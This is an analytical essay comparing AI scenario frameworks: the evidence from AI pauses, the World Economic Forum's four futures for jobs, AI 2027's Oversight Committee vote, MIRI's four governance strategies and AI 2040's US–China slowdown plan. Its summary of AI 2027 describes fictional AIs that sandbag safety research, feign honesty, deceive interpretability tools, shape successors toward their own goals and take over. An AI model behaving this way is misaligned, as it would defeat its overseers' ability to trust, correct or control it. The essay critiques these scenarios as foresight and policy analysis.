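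Some of this resembles Diplomacy, in which Özcan and colleagues imagined an AI agent escaping control and the American and Chinese leaders setting up a hotline. In their story, the US president responds by calling for a pause, whereas the actual president refused to slow AI down. Similar accidents can lead to different speeds depending on what one government decides, and an axis labelled only "speed" hides that decision. *AI 2027* shows the decision by making a slowdown a branch point, and *AI 2040* proposes a slowdown as policy.

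### How much a short pause can reveal

The pauses are good evidence that companies can stop particular kinds of work, but weak evidence about how much they can slow AI as a whole. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the length doubles three times in a year and becomes 2³ = 8 times as great. If all progress stopped for two weeks, the yearly increase would be:

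2^(3 × 50/52) ≈ 7.4 times

Even a complete two-week halt would be hard to detect in measurements based on a few models, especially as METR considers its own results above 16 hours unreliable. The August pause covered only one kind of training at one company, whose researchers could work on other things in the meantime. The delay might still have mattered more than its length suggests if later projects were waiting for the results.

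New releases do not settle the question either. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google), shortly after OpenAI's wider pause began. Google must have done most of the work on that model earlier, so the announcement is weak evidence of how fast the industry was moving that month. It is also not evidence of what would happen if every leading developer stopped for a year, because rivals can take customers and researchers from a company that pauses alone, but not if they have all stopped too.

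A later slowdown would be equally hard to interpret. If the best models improved less in 2027, the cause might be the pauses, weaker results from larger training runs, a shortage of electricity or a fall in investment. To identify the cause, someone would have to examine what developers had tried to do and what had prevented them.

Planners can avoid some of this confusion by defining the axis as how fast AI would progress without new restraints, and considering pauses separately.

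The cause of an AI slowdown could affect whether an EU government should spend heavily on computing centres. If AI slows because larger models have stopped improving, Europe may catch up and stay level. If it slows because the United States has ordered a pause, Europe may catch up only until American companies restart. A simple speed axis would place both futures at the same point, although the investment could be sensible in the first and disappointing in the second.

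Separating technical speed from pauses gives four combinations, but they are not equally plausible. Fast progress makes alarming accidents more likely, and accidents make pauses more likely. A long pause during a slow period would need another cause, such as public anger over lost jobs.

Even speed without new restraints would not be purely technical, because it depends on how much companies such as OpenAI choose to invest.

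## Workforce readiness as an axis: the World Economic Forum's four futures for jobs

The World Economic Forum's white paper *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses two axes: AI progress and workers' skills. Most employers have no influence over how fast AI advances, but they decide whether to train their staff to use it.

The AI advancement axis covers the pace and scale of progress in AI's capabilities and autonomy, from incremental to exponential. The workforce readiness axis covers how widely workers have the skills needed in an AI-driven economy, from limited to widespread. The Forum consulted chief strategy officers and addresses its advice to businesses, with no separate advice for governments, although they act in the scenarios.

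| | Limited readiness | Widespread readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI advancement | The Age of Displacement | Supercharged Progress |
| Incremental AI advancement | Stalled Progress | Co-Pilot Economy |

In Supercharged Progress, many occupations disappear, but workers adapt quickly and some oversee hundreds of AI agents. The world economy grows by nearly 10 percent a year, while laws and welfare systems lag behind. In The Age of Displacement, businesses cannot find enough skilled people and automate instead. Technology performs more than half of all work tasks, up from 22 percent in 2025, and mass unemployment follows.

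AI changes work more gradually in the other two scenarios. In Co-Pilot Economy, AI skills are as common as basic digital skills were in the early 2020s, and most people use AI for parts of their existing jobs. In Stalled Progress, workers lack those skills, so a few companies benefit and many displaced workers move into less secure jobs.

Neither axis has a good measure. The five best models already averaged 84.2 percent on the benchmark the Forum uses to track AI capability, which leaves little room to record exponential progress. The Forum also acknowledges that no standard global measure of AI literacy exists, so a company would struggle to tell which column its country is heading for.

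### Who sets readiness

The Forum writes that today's investments in people will determine how well businesses and societies adapt. Employers make many of those investments. IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026) reports that employers in the Forum's latest survey estimated that 64 of every 100 workers will need training by 2032. They expect to train 31 of them for their current roles and 19 for different ones. The remaining 14 will probably not get the training they need, up from 11 in the 2025 survey.

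Cost may be one reason. According to BusinessToday's *AI leads the future of work*, only 14 percent of employers expect the returns on training to exceed its cost within three months. Three months is short, so the figure is weak evidence of whether training pays over several years.

Governments fund training and decide much of what schools teach. The World Economic Forum's *Global Economic Futures* (2025) reports that spending on workforce training in OECD countries has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1 percent of GDP since 2008. Schools can do less than training to improve readiness by 2030, because most people who will be working that year had already left school when the Forum published its scenarios.

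Workers can choose to learn, but their choices are limited. IT-Online reports that about six in ten routes from a shrinking job to a growing one require a change of field. For cashiers, the survey lists no similar job that employers expect to grow. No single group can determine workforce readiness, and according to Scoop's *Future Of Jobs Report 2025*, the Forum wants the public, private and education sectors to close the skills gap together.

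### Is a ready workforce always better?

In the two scenarios where AI advances exponentially, a ready workforce helps contain unemployment but does not protect most people's pay. Wages fall in most sectors in Supercharged Progress, where the workforce is ready, and around the world in The Age of Displacement, where it is not. Profit margins rise in both, although a handful of companies drive the increase in The Age of Displacement.

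These two scenarios differ in competition among AI developers as well as in workforce readiness. In Supercharged Progress, competition from open-source models keeps AI agents cheap. In The Age of Displacement, a few companies control the leading models and determine the cost of automation. Training more workers would not by itself break up those companies. As in the worked example of a pause, a reader who compares the two scenarios could mistake the effects of different external conditions for the effects of a choice.

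The two incremental scenarios are easier to compare, because AI companies' valuations fall sharply in both. Productivity, consumer confidence and profit margins rise in Co-Pilot Economy, where the workforce is ready. In Stalled Progress, where it isn't, productivity gains are patchy, and confidence and margins fall. But many highly skilled workers gain bargaining power there because they are scarce. Skilled trades also become more valuable, so an electrician could be better off in Stalled Progress than in Co-Pilot Economy.

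The Forum does not show how much money or working time readiness requires. Its eight indicators for each scenario include unemployment and profit margins but not training budgets or working hours spent on training. It describes retraining as a burden on public finances only in The Age of Displacement, where workers are not ready. In the scenarios where workers are ready, it mentions investment in skills mainly as a reason for success.

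### The Forum's advice

The Forum recommends nine "no-regret" strategies that should help businesses in any scenario. Several would raise readiness, such as building AI learning into daily work, developing their own training capacity, working with education providers, and having older workers learn from younger colleagues. The Forum also recommends better data and small, low-risk experiments with AI.

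The matrix cannot test whether the training advice works, because each column already includes the result of training. In Supercharged Progress, a radical redesign of education and training has enabled workers to adapt. In Co-Pilot Economy, early investments in training and other preparations "pay off", according to the World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026). In the two unready scenarios, training remains outdated. No scenario covers the case where employers pay for good, modern training but the skills become useless soon after workers learn them.

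One reason to doubt the advice is that automation in the Age of Displacement costs much less than retraining large numbers of workers, so an employer that trained its clerks might regret it. The Forum's specific advice for that scenario covers human oversight, data standards, a wider choice of AI suppliers and planning for weaker demand, but no training programme. It does recommend expanding training in Co-Pilot Economy, where the workforce is already ready.

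The World Economic Forum concludes in *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) that AI's promise "can only be realized if people have the right skills". The Forum assumed much of this when it wrote the scenarios, so they are not evidence for it. The claim also fits poorly with the scenario The Age of Displacement, where productivity soars without a ready workforce, unless "promise" means gains that most people share.

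The axis and the advice overlapped more in *Global Economic Futures*, which crossed technology with human capital and addressed governments as well as businesses. It recommended that they modernise education and training, so governments' own policies were part of both the human capital axis and the recommended strategies.

### Retraining as an option

A company that wants to test retraining needs scenarios that don't fix its own training programme in advance. It can keep AI advancement as one axis and take the other from the drivers of change the Forum names, which include geoeconomic fragmentation, the green transition, demographic change and the convergence of AI with robotics.

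Geoeconomic fragmentation, in which countries restrict trade, investment and the movement of workers, is probably the best choice of axis. Robotics is likely to advance along with AI, so those two axes would not be independent. BusinessToday's *89 million net new jobs by 2032* reports that the Forum expects demographic change to add 11.2 million net jobs, more than any other trend. But ageing is fairly predictable over a few years, so a company can plan for it without making it an axis.

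The first paper in the same series, the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025), already has an axis from a stable to a volatile geopolitical context. In its survey of chief strategy officers, 52 percent chose fragmentation as one of the trends that would most affect multinational companies' strategies, while 24 percent chose talent shortages and workforce transformation. Only 25 officers answered, and they rated importance rather than uncertainty. The paper treats developing workers' skills as a strategy, not an axis.

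Suppose a company needs people who can supervise AI agents. With invented figures, it could compare its options as follows.

- A worker with the right skills adds €6,000 a year while the skills remain useful. They last five years if AI advances incrementally and one year if it advances exponentially.
- Retraining an existing employee costs €10,000.
- Recruiting someone who already has the skills costs €4,000 in a stable world, where the company can hire abroad, and €20,000 in a volatile one, where visas are scarce.
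- The company can also retrain a tenth of its staff now and the rest a year later, if the skills are still useful.

The table shows the average gain or loss per job over five years, in euros, compared with doing nothing.

| Future | Retrain everyone now | Retrain a tenth first | Recruit now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI, stable world | −4,000 | −400 | 2,000 |
| Exponential AI, volatile world | −4,000 | −400 | −14,000 |
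| Incremental AI, stable world | 20,000 | 14,600 | 26,000 |
| Incremental AI, volatile world | 20,000 | 14,600 | 10,000 |

Retraining everyone is the best option in only one of the four futures, so it is not a no-regret strategy. A cautious company could still reasonably choose it, because its largest regret is €6,000, compared with €11,400 for retraining a tenth first, €14,000 for recruiting and €26,000 for doing nothing.

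The table can also be used to test "start small", another of the Forum's no-regret strategies. Retraining only a tenth of the staff at first limits the loss if AI advances exponentially. If it advances incrementally, the delay costs €5,400 per job compared with retraining everyone immediately.

These results depend heavily on how long the skills last and what they are worth. In Supercharged Progress, the extra pay for workers with AI skills nearly doubles, which suggests that rapid progress could make the skills more valuable. If one year of these skills were worth €10,000 instead of €6,000, retraining would break even in the exponential futures. A company could look for evidence on this before committing to a programme.

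### What the original matrix does better

The rebuilt set covers one company's decision, while The Age of Displacement shows what could happen if many companies made it. Each company automates because that is cheaper than training. Together they put so many people out of work that consumers cut their spending and governments lose tax revenue. A single company would leave this harm out of its calculation because its share of the harm would be tiny.

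The original matrix also shows clearly that the same progress in AI could lead to very different labour markets. Zee News' *AI could reshape jobs globally by 2030, asserts WEF white paper* drew this message from it and reported that choices by businesses and policymakers would play a decisive role. The Forum's version is probably more useful than a table of one company's costs for persuading employers and governments to fund training jointly.

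A single company also has good reason to use the Forum's matrix in its planning. The cost of recruiting depends on how many workers elsewhere already have the right skills, and one company can do little about that. A firm with 500 employees could train all of them without noticeably changing the national workforce, so national readiness is an external uncertainty for that firm. If it hires only locally, readiness may matter more to it than geopolitics.

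This defence does not extend to everyone the Forum hopes to influence. A single company may have to take national readiness as given, but businesses and governments are trying to change it together through the Forum's Reskilling Revolution programme, in which they develop joint training strategies. People from Siemens, Volkswagen and Volvo also contributed to the white paper.

The 500-person firm could use the original matrix if it treated the skills of the national workforce as the axis and its own training as an option. It might find that training is most valuable in Stalled Progress, where skilled recruits are scarce, and less valuable in Co-Pilot Economy, where it could hire workers trained by others. A reader of the Forum's scenarios could easily conclude the opposite, because the Forum describes training as beneficial in the scenarios where the workforce is ready. The firm would also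 have to test ways to keep the people it trained, since rivals in Stalled Progress would be eager to hire them.

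## AI 2027: a committee vote as the branch point

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), humanity's survival depends on one committee vote, whereas whether a country's workforce is ready for AI depends on decisions by thousands of employers.

The AI Futures Project, a research group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research, so each model helps build the next one sooner. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of its newest model, Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human, and makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. In October 2027 the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The branch point is a decision about whether to keep using Agent-4.

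### From warning signs to a vote

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has not taken on the goals its developers tried to give it. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. During training, its developers could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so Agent-4 learned to look honest rather than be honest. OpenBrain still depends on it for much of its daily work, including cybersecurity.

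In September, OpenBrain's tests suggest that Agent-4 is holding back on some safety research, and tools that examine its internal activity pick up signs of deception. The evidence is inconclusive because the tools often raise false alarms and AI systems often behave oddly for harmless reasons. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a real company would miss such a problem. Both endings therefore assume that OpenBrain was lucky enough to find warning signs, without which the committee would have nothing to vote on.

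The safety team circulates a memo asking OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4 and use the older Agent-3 to design a more transparent successor, even if that successor is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits to demand a pause. The White House is worried about misalignment, job losses and the power of a single private company. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of government employees and company leaders.

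The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project now depends on a model that may be working against them, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give away America's lead. The government could protect the lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and both seem unlikely. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed, with more safety training and better monitoring.

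The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, so switching two votes would change the result. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment. But the public pressure and the warning signs are the same in both versions, and the scenario does not explain why they persuade two more members in the slowdown ending.

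The committee does not do what the researchers asked in either ending, so AI 2027 does not show what would follow from an immediate stop. In the race ending, the committee largely follows the chief executive's compromise. In the slowdown ending, it restricts Agent-4 at first and shuts it down only after finding stronger evidence.

### The two endings

In the race ending, OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests rather than follow OpenBrain's rules. Agent-5 wins the trust of the committee and then the government. In November 2027, China offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, and the US president refuses because America is winning. Both countries let their AIs direct a huge military build-up. In 2029 they agree to replace those AIs with a jointly designed one,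 but it serves the goals of the AIs that designed it and kills almost everyone in 2030.

In the slowdown ending, the committee makes it harder for copies of Agent-4 to coordinate, and OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment experts. They find proof that Agent-4 has been lying, and the company shuts it down. OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read in English. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but researchers can see how, and they use what they learn to build an aligned model, Safer-2, by January 2028. Safer-2 is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so slowing down has delayed OpenBrain by about three months.

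OpenBrain also loses its lead over DeepCent because of the slowdown. To protect the shrinking lead, the president uses emergency powers in November 2027 to close the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent still catches up by December, but the extra computing power and American cyberattacks on DeepCent help OpenBrain pull ahead again in early 2028. By April, OpenBrain has an AI far more intelligent than any human, and this one appears to be aligned. It makes a secret bargain with China's AI, which is misaligned and willing to betray its government. The two countries sign a peace treaty, poverty and many diseases disappear, and a bloodless coup in 2030 brings democracy to China.

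Even this ending leaves open who will rule. The Oversight Committee controls the AIs, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think its members could plausibly either give up their power or keep it permanently.

The name "slowdown" also overstates the restraint in that ending. After about three months, OpenBrain is racing again. In February 2028 the president rejects a compromise with China and chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". In April some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead anyway. In the race ending, the AI is far beyond human geniuses in every field in mid-2028, although it may have reached that level earlier. The two endings thus differ much more in how safe the AI is than in when it arrives.

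### What differs apart from the vote

The last column of the table shows how far each difference follows from the committee's decision.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Does the vote cause the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Quick fixes hide the problem | Researchers solve it in about three months | Partly: the vote gives them time but cannot make the problem solvable |
| Lead over China | Grows from two months to three | Disappears, then returns | Partly: slowing down loses the lead, and other decisions restore it |
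| Rival American companies | No forced merger | Their leaders accept one | No: this depends on the president and the companies |
| A pause agreed with China | China offers concessions and the president refuses | Neither government gives way | No: these are later decisions |
| China's AI | Misaligned | Misaligned | No difference |
| People who control the AIs | Soon lose control | Could seize power, but keep the 2028 election mostly fair | Partly: they keep control because of the vote, but how they use it is up to them |

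This is a good comparison in some ways, because the endings share the same history, the same misaligned model and the same Chinese rival. Two scenarios written separately would be much harder to compare. Alignment also seems equally hard in both endings. In the race ending, Agent-4 manages to give Agent-5 the goals it wants, so the technical problem is solvable there too, but the people at OpenBrain never seriously try to solve it.

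Both endings could therefore belong to one column of the decision table for a pause, where alignment is solved only with a pause and slowing down is plainly right. The four members who vote against slowing down in the second ending presumably think a different column applies. They might think the warning signs are false alarms or the quick fixes will work. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that most people they have talked to at leading AI companies do not expect to need a slowdown. For those people, the most useful addition would be an ending in which the committee votes to continue and the AI turns out to be safe. They could then argue about how likely that ending is.

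AI 2027 also lacks an ending in which the committee slows down and the result is still bad. The researchers might fail, or DeepCent might overtake OpenBrain with a misaligned AI. The slowdown ending comes close to the second outcome, but the forced merger prevents it. Officials had drawn up the merger plan in August, before the branch, and expected a political and legal nightmare if the companies resisted. In the story, the companies' leaders agree to it, so the scenario doesn't show how the vote to slow down would have turned out without their help.

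Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that after a vote to slow down, four things have to go right:

- Researchers solve alignment in time (50 percent).
- The other companies give up their computing power (60 percent).
- The United States and China avoid a war (80 percent).
- Nobody on the committee seizes power (70 percent).

If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of a good outcome is:

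0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 17 percent

If the chance of a good outcome after a vote to continue is 5 percent, slowing down raises the chance by about 12 percentage points. That is an excellent reason to slow down, but the difference is much smaller than the contrast between the two endings, extinction and the settlement of the solar system.

### A forecast beside a search for success

The endings also differ because Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote them in different ways. They wrote the race ending by starting in the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, with no particular ending in mind, and they started over many times. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and asked what would most probably lead to humans staying in control.

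Kokotajlo and Lifland add in *Footnotes*, the notes to the online edition, that the second ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. In the typology of Börjeson and colleagues, the race ending is explorative, while the slowdown ending is partly normative because it starts from a desired result.

The race ending describes what the authors expect after a vote to continue, while the slowdown ending describes a route to success after a vote to slow down. The differences between the endings therefore come partly from the vote and partly from the search for a happy ending. To separate these effects, the authors could write a second slowdown ending by the method they used for the race and accept whatever it led to. They could also look for the most plausible way a vote to continue might turn out well. AI 2027 reports that they explored many other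 branches while writing, and it invites readers to write their own.

The most detailed criticism of the slowdown ending comes from Max Harms, who shares most of the authors' fears and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives his own opinion and not the institute's, he calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He accepts that the authors did not mean the slowdown ending to be realistic but thinks it is even less realistic than they believe.

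Harms doubts that the American and Chinese leaders would take misalignment so seriously, because they are used to managing people and would probably ask for better oversight rather than a different kind of AI. He thinks that if one country stopped and went back to older models, the other would overtake it. If both stopped, he expects that some developers would move to other countries and both governments would continue research in secret. He also finds the calm American election of 2028 hard to believe.

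In AI 2027, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it, but Harms thinks the leading American companies are close together and will probably stay so. If he is right, a committee that oversees one company could not decide the pace of AI, because another company could have its own Agent-4 within weeks. He also expects Agent-4 to foresee the risk of a shutdown and prepare for it, so a vote to slow down might come too late. Both objections make the vote less decisive, but they don't make it any safer to keep using Agent-4.

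Harms still thinks slowing down is urgent and important, though he rejects AI 2027's story of how it succeeds. His case for a slowdown doesn't rely on that story.

### The disclaimers

AI 2027 denies that either ending is a plan. In one note, Kokotajlo and Lifland observe that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true, and they add, "We emphatically are not doing this". They hope that what they describe never happens.

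In an appendix entitled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they disagree with many of the choices in both endings and will publish their own policy proposals later. *AI 2040: Plan A* has since set out such a proposal. In another appendix, they describe the slowdown ending as their best guess at how people could "muddle through" with luck, intense technical work and virtuous people winning power struggles, and they admit that its assumptions about alignment are optimistic.

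But AI 2027 does recommend choosing to slow down. The first of these appendices also states that this choice is better than racing, so the disclaimer covers everything that happens after the vote but not the vote itself. This position is reasonable but easy to misread, either by taking the whole slowdown ending as advice or by concluding that AI 2027 offers no opinion about the decision.

AI 2027 refers readers to its appendix on the slowdown ending just before the two endings, where they are most likely to need it. Its denial about self-fulfilling prophecy is in a note to the introduction.

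### Saffron Huang's criticism and Kokotajlo's reply

Saffron Huang, who researches the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, criticised *AI 2027* on social media soon after it came out and explained her objections in a podcast interview, Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. In her view, *AI 2027* presents its story as the work of expert forecasters, which makes it seem inevitable, and uses a footnote to say that its writers hope it will not happen. She asks why, if they want to prevent it, they don't show readers where people could change the outcome. She prefers to think of the future as something people construct. She also says that a friend who works in AI safety found the scenario depressing and discouraging.

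She also objects to the vote as a very neat picture of power, in which two more or less random people decide between human extinction and a flourishing civilisation across the galaxy. She complains that elsewhere in the story important things simply happen. For example, businesses replace workers with AI as soon as the technology is good enough, although real managers would have to decide to do it. She also thinks AI 2027 underrates coordination between countries, which is central to discussions of climate change.

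Kokotajlo replied to her on social media, and Huang summarises his answer in the interview. He said the authors did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to have that much influence. They would later publish a positive vision and policy proposals, which people would understand better once they had seen where events were heading by default. He also argued that there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public debate was better than asking a few powerful people to use their influence privately.

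Huang thought this made sense, but she also thought Kokotajlo probably underestimated his influence. She would have waited and published the forecast and the proposals together, which would have given worried readers something to do. She does not discuss the drawbacks. Readers who disliked the proposals might have dismissed the forecast as propaganda for them, and Kokotajlo and his coauthors would have found it harder to claim that they were not mixing the two.

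In the MIRI review, Harms takes up the same worry about self-fulfilling prophecies. He agrees that people must not assume a race is unavoidable, but he thinks forecasters should say what they believe, and he finds the race ending believable. He thinks people are more likely to stop racing if they all understand why racing is a bad strategy.

### Choices without a branch

Huang's interviewer at Reboot says AI 2027 has hidden decision points, where people could have chosen differently but the scenario follows only one course. The table lists some of them.

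| Date | Choice | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | To sideline or dismiss employees who sympathise with AI safety | OpenBrain, under new government security rules |
| August 2027 | Not to take up Chinese approaches about arms control | The US government |
| September 2027 | To leave cybersecurity to Agent-4 | OpenBrain |
| November 2027, race ending | To refuse a treaty on a pause | The US president |
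| December 2027, slowdown ending | To do nothing about a mutual slowdown | The American and Chinese governments |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | To seek victory over China rather than a deal | The US president |

Some of these choices might have made better branch points. In November 2027, the president refuses the treaty, which could have slowed both countries at once and so answered the main argument against slowing down alone. The AI is manipulating its overseers by then, so the treaty might have come too late, but in the story humans' last plausible chance to keep control comes in December. The August choice comes before the AI has any such influence. A branch in August would have let readers examine a negotiated slowdown, which neither ending contains.

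On the other hand, the vote makes human choice easier to see in AI 2027 than in most scenarios. AI 2027 names a committee, describes its evidence, gives the arguments on both sides and makes the result close. Many writers would have let AI progress "slow down" or "speed up" without naming anybody responsible. A member of Congress could read the scene and ask who should sit on such a committee, what evidence should be enough to stop a project, and whether company leaders should vote on the future of their own product.

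The vote also depends on people outside the committee. Without the researchers who write the memo, the whistleblower who leaks it and the public that reacts, the government might never have created the committee. This weakens Huang's charge that two random people decide everything. The charge would be weaker still if AI 2027 had shown what changed the two votes, because readers could then see which kinds of pressure work.

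Huang's criticism and this defence mostly apply to different readers. The vote is a real decision for someone who might sit on the committee or help design it, but it is close to an external uncertainty for a teacher or a small business owner, and the scenario doesn't advise them on preparing for either result. The British government is in a similar position, because OpenBrain promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment but defined deployment so narrowly that the government knows nothing about its best ones. British officials could sensibly treat the two endings as external scenarios and ask which agreements would have kept them informed in both.

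### What Kokotajlo said about accuracy in 2026

The story's critical events are set in late 2027, so nobody can yet check the vote against reality. The best available evidence about the method comes from an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through it with him year by year. Kokotajlo said that he had used a very similar method for both, and that reality had turned out closer to the 2021 story than even he expected.

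He had foreseen AI assistants, models that reason step by step before answering, and systems in which several AI agents check one another's work. He was wrong about how quickly companies would build new chip factories. He also expected large amounts of AI propaganda to divide the internet into political camps. He said he had basically been wrong about this, although he remains unsure how much hidden propaganda there is. One explanation he offered is that technology companies became less willing to favour one political side.

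Kokotajlo told Collier that a complete story is far less likely to come true than a few specific claims, and that he never expected every detail to be right. He still defends writing scenarios because spelling out each step can show that a future is more plausible than it first seemed, or that its plot is incoherent. He recommends doing this alongside ordinary forecasts with dates and probabilities. His regrets about the 2021 scenario were fairly small. He had predicted that assistants would play video games with their users, and thought he should have roughly estimated whether that would be profitable. He also said that his claims about chip factories were not quantitative enough to judge properly.

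Kokotajlo and Lifland state in the first of their notes that *AI 2027* is faster than its authors' median forecasts for artificial general intelligence, because it shows something like the single most likely course of events. Unexpected events are more likely to cause long delays than equally large speedups, so the median is later than the scenario's date. For this reason, Harms predicted that readers would look back on the scenario and think it had been too fast.

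The 2021 scenario predicted what AI systems would be able to do more accurately than how companies and political groups would use them. This gives some support to the part of *AI 2027* that leads up to Agent-4, but much less to its account of how a committee, a president and five rival companies would respond. Kokotajlo did get at least one political prediction right in 2021. He foresaw the conflict over American restrictions on selling chips to China, although he expected it in 2024 and it came in 2022.

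## Policies presented as scenarios: MIRI's four strategies and AI 2040: Plan A

The British government's AI scenarios vary outside conditions but leave out new policy by the government itself. Two American scenario sets do almost the reverse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways for governments to handle advanced AI. The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with a scenario about the policy it wants the United States to adopt. Both sets make policies easy to compare, but mainly under their authors' views of how soon superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) could arrive and how dangerous it would be.

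### Four government strategies

Barnett and Scher are on MIRI's governance team and write partly for US national security officials. Their four scenarios differ mainly in what governments do.

- In Off Switch and Halt, countries first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They later use it to halt frontier AI, possibly for decades, until researchers have good reason to think that development can safely resume.
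- In US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere.
- In Light-Touch, governments leave AI companies mostly alone, much as they did in 2025.
- In Threat of Sabotage, the United States and China threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and the threats keep progress slow.

Barnett and Scher favour the halt because they expect people to lose control of superintelligence if developers build it soon, and they think no other scenario deals adequately with that danger. A national project would have to stay ahead of China, keep its models from terrorists, avoid a war and solve alignment, all while moving quickly. Its leaders would then have to resist seizing power. Light-Touch probably cannot last, because governments will step in once AI matters to their armed forces. Threat of Sabotage works only if AI projects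 are secure enough to keep out terrorists but still open enough for rival governments to see in and interfere.

The table gives their ratings for four dangers. Lock-in means a lasting bad outcome, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
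| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt has the lowest rating in every column, or ties for it, so it comes first whether or not a reader thinks war is worse than dictatorship. But the ratings leave out the difficulty of bringing about a halt and the delay to AI's benefits, which Barnett and Scher list separately as drawbacks.

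The United States also has more control over some of these scenarios than others. It can choose light regulation or a national project on its own, but a halt needs China's agreement, and China could start threatening sabotage whatever the United States prefers.

### Changing the assumptions behind the ranking

Barnett and Scher list their main assumptions in an appendix and accept that their plans would change if these were badly wrong. In all four scenarios, they assume that alignment is a hard technical problem that may take decades to solve, that AI will go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than ten years, and that defences against AI-enabled weapons, especially biological ones, will be too weak.

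If alignment were easy instead, loss of control would become a low risk in every row. The other three columns could stay as they are, and the halt would still match or beat every alternative on these four dangers.

The recommendation to halt is less secure. Barnett and Scher want a halt mainly to prevent human extinction, and easy alignment would remove the main way they expect extinction to happen. Decades without better AI would be a lot to give up just to reduce the other risks. Barnett and Scher also argue that nobody can win a race to superintelligence, because a misaligned one would kill everyone whichever country built it. If alignment were easy, the winner could gain enormous power, which would make countries less willing to stop racing and perhaps make war more likely.

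If defences against biological weapons and other misuse also work well, misuse might become a low risk in Light-Touch. Light-Touch would then differ from the halt only in the risk of war, and only by one step. Because Light-Touch needs no treaty and brings economic benefits fastest, a government could reasonably prefer it under these two conditions.

The assumption that a halt is feasible matters just as much. The low ratings describe a halt that works, whereas a government can only decide to seek one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent under a working halt and 50 percent under a national project. If the United States seeks a halt, fails and joins the race late, the chance is 60 percent. Let q be the probability that it gets a working halt. Seeking one is safer than starting a national project if:

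10q + 60(1 − q) < 50

This requires q to be above 0.2. If alignment were easier and the three figures were 5, 10 and 15 percent, q would have to be above 0.5. Easier alignment can therefore make it unwise to attempt a treaty, even if a working halt would still be the safest outcome.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher acknowledge that there isn't enough political will for a halt, so they ask governments to build the off switch first. That request is easier to defend than the halt itself, because building the switch commits nobody to using it, and the switch would help against terrorism even if alignment turned out to be easy. The main danger, which they also acknowledge, is that a government could abuse it.

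### A deal between the United States and China

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents one policy, Plan A, as a scenario and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consultancy, reports that the intended readers are US policymakers and that Thomas Larsen, the first of six named authors, had the final say.

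In *AI 2040: Plan A*, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown. China agrees because its leaders also worry about social disorder and AI that nobody controls, and because they fear what the United States might do if it built superintelligence first. Alexander (2026), who wrote parts of the scenario, adds in *Introducing Plan A* that an enforced tie would suit China because it is behind.

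Neither country has to trust the other. The deal works in stages.

1. The owners of large data centres and the companies that supply them declare what they have bought and sold, and each country inspects the other's sites. By the end of 2029, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its computing power for AI.
2. Developers stop all new training. Existing models keep running, and both sides fit each other's data centres with devices that check that nobody is training new ones.
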